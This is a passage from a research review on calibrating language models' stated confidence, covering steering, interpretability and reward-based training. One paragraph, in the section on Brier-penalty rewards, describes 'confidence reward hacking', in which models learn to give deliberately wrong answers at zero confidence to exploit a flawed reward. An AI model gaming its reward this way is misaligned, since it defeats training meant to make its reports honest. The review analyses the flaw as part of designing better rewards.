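Qwen's results allow a firmer check, because its accuracy was 17.0% on PopQA, 20.8% on NQOpen, a set drawn from Google searches, and 62.5% on MMLU:

| Questions | Brier score, unchanged model | Best Brier score after steering | Brier score of one constant rating |
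|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| MMLU | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

Steering removed most of the inflation in ratings on PopQA and NQOpen, two sets of factual questions, but the corrected ratings were barely better than giving every answer the same rating. On MMLU they were worse than that baseline. The study doesn't report AUROC, so the small advantage on PopQA and NQOpen may come from information already in the original, inflated ratings.

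The paper also compares its repair with Platt scaling, which fits a simple formula to ratings of answers already marked right or wrong. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in all four comparisons, including 0.008 on Llama's PopQA ratings, and it normally leaves the order of the ratings unchanged. The researchers don't claim that their repair beats such methods. They present it as further evidence that the components inflate confidence, and it is convincing evidence of that. Steering also reduced the PopQA calibration error in Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.647 to 0.068.

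### Steering the wording of answers

There is less evidence about the certainty expressed in an answer's wording. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used another language model to score how much doubt each answer expressed. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the question, separately for the questions that drew the most doubtful answers and those that drew the most certain ones, and took the difference. Steering along this single direction made answers sound more or less doubtful in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A direction computed from trivia questions also worked on two other sets of questions.

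The model's wording depended only loosely on its internal uncertainty. The researchers measured that uncertainty by semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning varies among repeated answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on trivia but 0.05 on PopQA.

They then used steering to bring the two into line. For answers that a detector flagged as likely errors, a program added doubt in proportion to the gap between the internal uncertainty and the doubt in the wording. These are averages over the three question sets, with the original figure first and the steered one second:

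| Model | Wrong answers stated confidently | Right answers | Refusals | Correlation of wording with internal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 22% | 49% → 46% | 19% → 28% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% → 29% | 45% → 43% | 8% → 21% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% → 35% | 36% → 35% | 16% → 22% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% → 24% | 64% → 63% | 6% → 10% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

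Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, with a small loss of right answers. The models could therefore express doubt but mostly didn't, as separate generation predicts. But the program had to sample many answers to calculate when a model should be doubtful, so that information came from outside the ordinary answering process. Confident errors fell less when a probe was used to estimate it instead.

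Much of the improvement came from refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the drop in confident errors came from wrong answers that disappeared, and a third from wrong answers that now carried a hedge. Ji and colleagues note that before steering, the models rarely expressed doubt without refusing to answer. The direction may therefore represent whether a model answers more than whether it hedges. Ji and colleagues also prompted the models to express uncertainty when building the direction, so it may not control how the models word their answers without such a prompt.

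Random directions of the same strength also helped. On trivia, they cut Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real direction cut them to 19.0%. The real direction had a much clearer advantage on the other two sets, where it reduced confident errors more than twice as much as the random directions did.

### Words, abstention and numbers in the same model

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing doubt in Qwen3 4B, using short logic stories instead of factual questions. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the model is told only that it isn't in the white one. The model has to say whether the pencil is in the blue box. The story itself leaves the answer uncertain, so the model only has to work out that two boxes remain and needs no information about its own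 error rate.

In 300 stories that left a question unsettled, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a number from 1 to 5. When the story did settle the question, the model expressed certainty every time. Lack of access to the relevant information does not explain the 80% well, because the model usually chose "might" or "could" when completing sentences about the same stories.

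The numbers may exaggerate the failure, though. The prompt asked the model how confident it was about the answer to the yes-or-no question, but had it write the number without answering first. The model could have written 5 because it was certain that the story leaves the question open. Any number below 5 counted as uncertain, so the test measured how often the model gave the top score.

To see what controls the wording, the researchers used a transcoder, which is trained to imitate part of a model using many units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They found 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model toward words like "might". Suppressing them where the model had hedged correctly cut its accuracy from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the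 model's default, supported by many shared features, and that a small set of features has to override it before the model hedges. If assistants work the same way on factual questions, this would help explain why they usually answer without hedging when nobody asks them to express doubt.

Strengthening the 20 features in the cases of false certainty corrected 32 of 34 errors in certainty expressed in words, 30 of 82 failures to abstain, and 1 of 241 numerical ratings. The better result for words was expected, because the researchers had selected the features for their effect on words. In the numerical errors, the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95, which made the output hard to change.

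At least in this model, the part that produces a hedge barely affects the numerical confidence the model states, and a method that corrects overconfidence in one may leave the other overconfident.

### How an automatic estimate fits with inflated ratings

Kumaran and colleagues describe a model that evaluates its answer before anyone asks, while *Wired for Overconfidence* describes components that raise confidence with little regard for truth. The two accounts fit together if the rating combines an evaluation with a constant push upward. Suppose the evaluation gives a right answer 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, and the model reports

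$$r = 0.7 + 0.25e,$$

where $e$ is the evaluation. The ratings are then 88% and 78%. The right answer still ranks higher, so the AUROC is unaffected, but the user sees a wrong answer with a rating of 78%.

The locations of the effects make this arrangement plausible. In Gemma, information from the line break reaches the final token in the middle layers. In the smaller models, the inflating components act at the final token, mostly in middle to late layers. But nobody has traced both effects in the same model, and the equation is only the simplest way to combine them.

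An upward push on stated confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the model's evaluation of its answers is also faulty. Gemma approved 68% of its wrong answers in a yes-or-no check, which has no confidence scale to inflate. Part of the problem seems to be a bias toward its own answers, since Gemma was less inclined to approve answers it hadn't produced in the error-checking study by Kumaran and colleagues. Removing an upward push would make such a model sound less sure without helping it tell which of its answers were wrong, much as happened when the repair flattened Llama's ratings.

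These interventions require full access to a model's hidden states, so researchers have used openly available models, mostly small ones. The inflating components were found in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and the override features in one with 4 billion. Kumaran and colleagues' main model has 27 billion, and GPT-4o was used only in tests of behaviour. The largest model steered in any of the studies was Llama 3.1 70B, which Ji and colleagues used. Before steering, the correlation between its wording and its internal uncertainty was 0.60, compared with 0.34 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so results from small models may overstate the gap between wording and internal uncertainty in larger ones.

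## Experiments that train models to state their confidence

Training changes the model itself, whereas steering and ablation change it only while it runs, so training allows a different test of the four explanations. Researchers can take a model whose stated confidence barely follows its accuracy and reward it for accurate confidence reports. If the reports then track accuracy on kinds of question left out of training, the model probably already had usable information but had not been rewarded for reporting it. If they improve only on questions like those in training, the model may have learned from the training labels which topics it gets wrong. If the reports don't improve at all, the result is harder to interpret, because a poor training method can fail even on a model that has the information.

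Two early experiments fine-tuned GPT-3 to express confidence in its answers. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained it to follow each answer with a statement such as "90% confidence". Its stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on questions that differed from the training ones, and there was evidence that this depended on information GPT-3 had represented before the fine-tuning. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3 to add expressions of certainty or uncertainty to its answers according to its token probabilities. When trained to use expressions of uncertainty, it was right 74% of the time with one and 83% without. When trained to use expressions of certainty, it was right 79% of the time with or without one.

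### A reward for an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $q$ is the stated confidence, the new reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

When an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

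The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. For an answer with a 40% chance, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |

If a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty, an honest report of confidence $p$ earns $p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that is 40% sure would lose 0.24 on average by reporting its confidence honestly, but nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence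 calibration*, call this exploit "confidence reward hacking". They prove that adding the reward for correctness prevents it only if the Brier penalty has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 2, the honest report at 40% earns 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, so the deliberate error, which earns 0, is again the better choice. In their experiments, some models learned to exploit rewards with this flaw on selected questions, while rewards without it were resistant to exploitation.

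The formula is also related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Tan and colleagues build rewards by combining those penalties over every threshold $t$. They treat a model that states 70% as having answered under each threshold below 70% and abstained under each one above. Weighting each threshold by $2(1-t)$ gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

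Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. The prompt included other, irrelevant paragraphs, and the researchers removed none, one or both of the necessary ones. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six sets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. A comparison model learned from the same data with the ordinary reward. These results are for verbal confidence:

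| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New sets: accuracy | New sets: AUROC | New sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The results on the new sets matter most, because on HotpotQA the model could learn to report low confidence when the prompt lacked a paragraph it needed, which requires no knowledge of its own reliability. That strategy can't explain an AUROC of 0.68 on trivia and mathematics. The corrected reward models in the preference-training experiments mainly lowered reported confidence, whereas this reward also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on questions unlike those in training. This is good evidence that the model had information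 that its stated confidence had not reflected.

Rewarding the model for reporting its confidence accurately seems to have improved calibration much more than prompting it to analyze its uncertainty. The model trained with this reward normally wrote such an analysis before stating its confidence, but without the analysis its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. The model trained with the ordinary reward still had an ECE of 0.34 when it wrote the same kind of analysis.

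MIT EECS's article on the work, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90% with no loss of accuracy. The error fell that much on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.03, but by only a little over half on the new datasets. The near-perfect ECE on HotpotQA also overstates how informative the models' confidence reports were. Their Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 a model would get by always reporting its average accuracy of 62%. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the reports had an AUROC of only 0.60 on other subjects. The trained models could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

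### Questions the model cannot answer

Fine-tuning on example answers can also affect how a model responds to questions it can't answer. Kang and colleagues studied this with Llama 2 7B. They measured what the model answered and how often it said "I don't know", but not its stated confidence. They first sorted the training questions by how well the base model could already answer them. This avoids the problem Schulman described, that trainers don't know which facts the model has learned.

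Their hypothesis is that a model can't easily learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, so it lowers its training loss by learning what such answers are usually like. It then gives the same kind of answer to any new question it doesn't recognize. In symbols, its default is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

the one distribution of answers $P$ that gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples, where $s_i$ is the answer or reward attached to example $i$.

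In a multiple-choice test of this, every unfamiliar training question had "B" or "C" as its right answer. On new questions, the more unfamiliar the subject, the closer the model came to choosing "B" and "C" half the time each. When all four letters were equally common answers to the unfamiliar training questions, the model moved toward choosing each equally often.

One experiment compared three versions of Llama 2 trained on trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often on unfamiliar test questions. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions, and its rate of abstaining did not depend on familiarity. The examples of doubt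 therefore taught the model when to express doubt only if they were paired with questions it didn't know. The second version's results also show that Llama 2 had a usable signal of familiarity.

Rewards had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

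Reward models can have the same weakness. If the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data are all correct, it gives high scores to any claim it can't check. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama 2 itself, which were more often wrong where Llama 2 lacked knowledge. They then used each to train Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries. These are the shares of stated facts that were true:

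| Task | Fine-tuning only | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5 answers | Reward model trained on Llama 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The improvement came largely from leaving out details. When asked about the little-known programme *Sam and Friends*, the model that had only been fine-tuned invented a yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with the more cautious reward wrote that it was a series of short films with puppets. A model can thus match its statements to its knowledge better by being vaguer, without hedging.

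### A pre-registered attempt with Gemma

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) aimed to train Gemma 3 4B to report a confidence that matched its results over repeated attempts. Before collecting the data, Cacioli published the method and the results that would end the study. This was meant to prevent the selective reporting that occurs when researchers try several training recipes and publish the one that worked, which can make a method look more reliable than it is.

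Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The entropy of its first token, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible first tokens, reached 0.70, and the best probe reached 0.84. Cacioli then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

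Under the plan, the model trained only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that it would not train on wrong answers. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57% to 50%, which met the plan's condition for stopping the study. Cacioli attributed the failure to the filter, which had removed 893 questions, most of them with low confidence targets. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model learned to report that number.

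In a second attempt that was not part of the plan, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. The model used almost only two values:

| Reported confidence | Number of answers | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22% |
| 95% | 498 | 77% |

The confidence reports were much more informative, though each was about 18 points too extreme. A control model trained on the same answers but with shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of 0.50, so the improvement came from matching the targets to the questions.

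This positive result is weaker evidence than the negative one, because Cacioli chose the change after seeing why the first attempt had failed and tried it on one model with one random seed. The control makes a fluke unlikely, but only a new pre-registered study could show that the method works reliably. Accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points, so the training changed the model's answers as well as its stated confidence.

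The targets also measured accuracy rather than self-consistency. They counted right answers, which requires an answer key, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times received a target of 5%, whereas self-consistency would have given 95%. This explains the almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli gives for the ten-sample signal. Without an answer key, no one could compute that signal for a user's question. The model learned to predict its own accuracy on trivia. On MMLU, which it had not trained on, the AUROC was only 0.62, up from 0.54. Accuracy there rose by 23 points, but the trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, so the increase is hard to interpret.

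### Training the wording itself

When a model writes a biography, it makes many claims, and a reader can't tell from a single confidence score which of them to doubt. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another language model merge them into one, with each claim worded according to how often it appeared. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which read a paragraph $z$, saw a question $x$ and gave each possible answer a probability $f(x,z)$. The main part of the reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer $y$:

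$$R = \log f(x,z)_y.$$

The reward was −0.11 if the paragraph led the reader to assign 90% probability to the true answer, and −3.0 if the reader assigned it 5%. Because the reward depends on the probability assigned to the true answer, not to the model's preferred answer, deliberately giving a wrong answer and expressing doubt about it does not increase the reward.

Band and colleagues tested their trained model with simulated and human readers. Readers made much better calibrated forecasts with it than with a version of Llama 2 that the team had trained with reinforcement learning only to be factual, and it was at least as accurate. The training used trivia questions, but the improvement carried over to science exams, biomedical questions and biographies of 500 people. The requests for biographies did not mention confidence, so the biographies are evidence of how a model words its confidence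 unprompted. In the biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model said it was 75% confident that he had worked for Ferrari and McLaren, and uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne comes from South Africa, so the model was right to be uncertain, but both of the birthplaces it suggested were wrong. Some of the gain in accuracy on biographies came from less precise claims, as it did for Kang and colleagues.

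A simpler method needs no answer key. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often each answer agreed with the others. They added a hedge to match, such as "likely" for agreement between 55% and 70%, and fine-tuned the model on its own answers with the hedges included. They then tested it with an ordinary prompt that didn't ask for hedging, and scored the match between wording and consistency with the measure that Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced. These are the scores for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant:

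| Version and prompt | Training set (PopQA) | Google searches (NQ) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary prompt | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The method clearly made the model hedge unprompted, including on questions from other sets. The scores are weaker evidence that it hedged where it should have, because a model that hedged every answer to the same moderate degree would score about 0.75. The trained model also worded some answers oddly. When asked who directed "Two of Us", it replied that the director was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, which a reader might take as a denial rather than a poorly supported guess.

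Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, went back to numbers. Their models gave each sentence a confidence score, and the reward depended mainly on whether the score matched the model's consistency over repeated answers. The model also predicted what share of its scores would match. If its prediction was $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the true share was $F_{\text{gold}}$, the researchers computed

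$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

and multiplied the learning signal of better-than-average responses by $1 + Z$. A response for which the model predicted 90% and achieved 40% got a factor of 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction.

The added feedback made the training transfer much better to other question sets. After ordinary reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions from PopQA, Qwen3 8B scored 0.75 on that set but averaged only 0.51 over ten sets, slightly below its starting score of 0.54. With the added feedback, it averaged 0.83. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. All these scores use a revised version of the earlier measure.

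Qwen3 produced only the numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote the responses to express them as hedges. Human judges much preferred the rewritten responses to the repetitive phrases from the method of Eikema and colleagues. This design may be practical for a product, but it doesn't show that the trained model would choose suitable wording itself. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* found more direct evidence that a trained model can do this. Hedges from a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B were better calibrated than the original model's and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

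### What the trained models learned

A model could report its confidence more accurately on new questions because it uses its own uncertainty or because it has learned which questions are hard. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Each prediction came from a probe trained together with small changes to the model, so the study did not measure how models express confidence in words. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

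The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.73. The confidence that the models reported as a number before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. To find out what the predictions were tracking, the researchers compared them with output consistency, defined as

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

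On medical questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5 9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered specialties separate from those in training. The predictions of the arithmetic-trained models also tracked consistency more closely than accuracy when tested on medicine or science. Across all test questions, predictions followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

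Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to detect how concentrated their answers were, and separately learned which particular topics they got right. The general ability supports the view that models have usable information about themselves. But a model can't use it to recognize that Dar es Salaam isn't Tanzania's capital if it gives that answer every time. For such errors, the lack-of-access explanation still holds after training. The study used small models that answered without reasoning, so the results may differ for models that work through a problem first.

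To isolate self-knowledge in another way, *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from identical examples. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, which suggests that they had information the other models lacked. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model could do this by internally working out its answer and then describing it. That would still be useful for stating confidence, since a model that can preview its answers can also detect when they vary.

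Later tests have mostly found weaker evidence of self-knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the same comparison with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained to predict how their answers would change if a prompt changed. An outside predictor did as well as the model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that different models agree about which factual questions are hard, and that this difficulty can be recognised from the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a correctness predictor trained on many models' past answers that did about as well as probes built for each model. The small model-specific component that Kadavath and colleagues found is consistent with these results.

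*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an AI agent that works through long tasks for calibrated forecasts of its own success. The agent's AUROC for telling tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one version of the training gave a statistically significant gain. When the researchers compared attempts at the same depth, the agent had gained no reliable ability to tell good attempts at a task from bad ones.

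These results weaken the argument that better confidence reports show a model has access to its own knowledge, but the training is still useful because users benefit when a model learns which questions are hard. There is also some evidence that the training uses information already in the model. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined Llama 3 8B after confidence training and found changes consistent with the model reporting uncertainty that was already present. Training the model to write a special marker of uncertainty during its reasoning changed its internal computation more.

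Training a model to give calibrated numbers may also leave its ordinary answers unchanged. Damani and colleagues and Cacioli scored the number the prompt asked for and did not count hedges in answers to plain questions. The experiment on Qwen3 4B corrected the model's words but almost none of its numerical ratings, so an improvement in one may not carry over to the other. Band and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues trained the wording directly and tested it without asking for confidence, so their results are better evidence of what users would see. But Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants and did no preference training afterward. If a developer taught a model these hedges before preference training, a reward model that scores hedged answers lower could lead the model to drop them.
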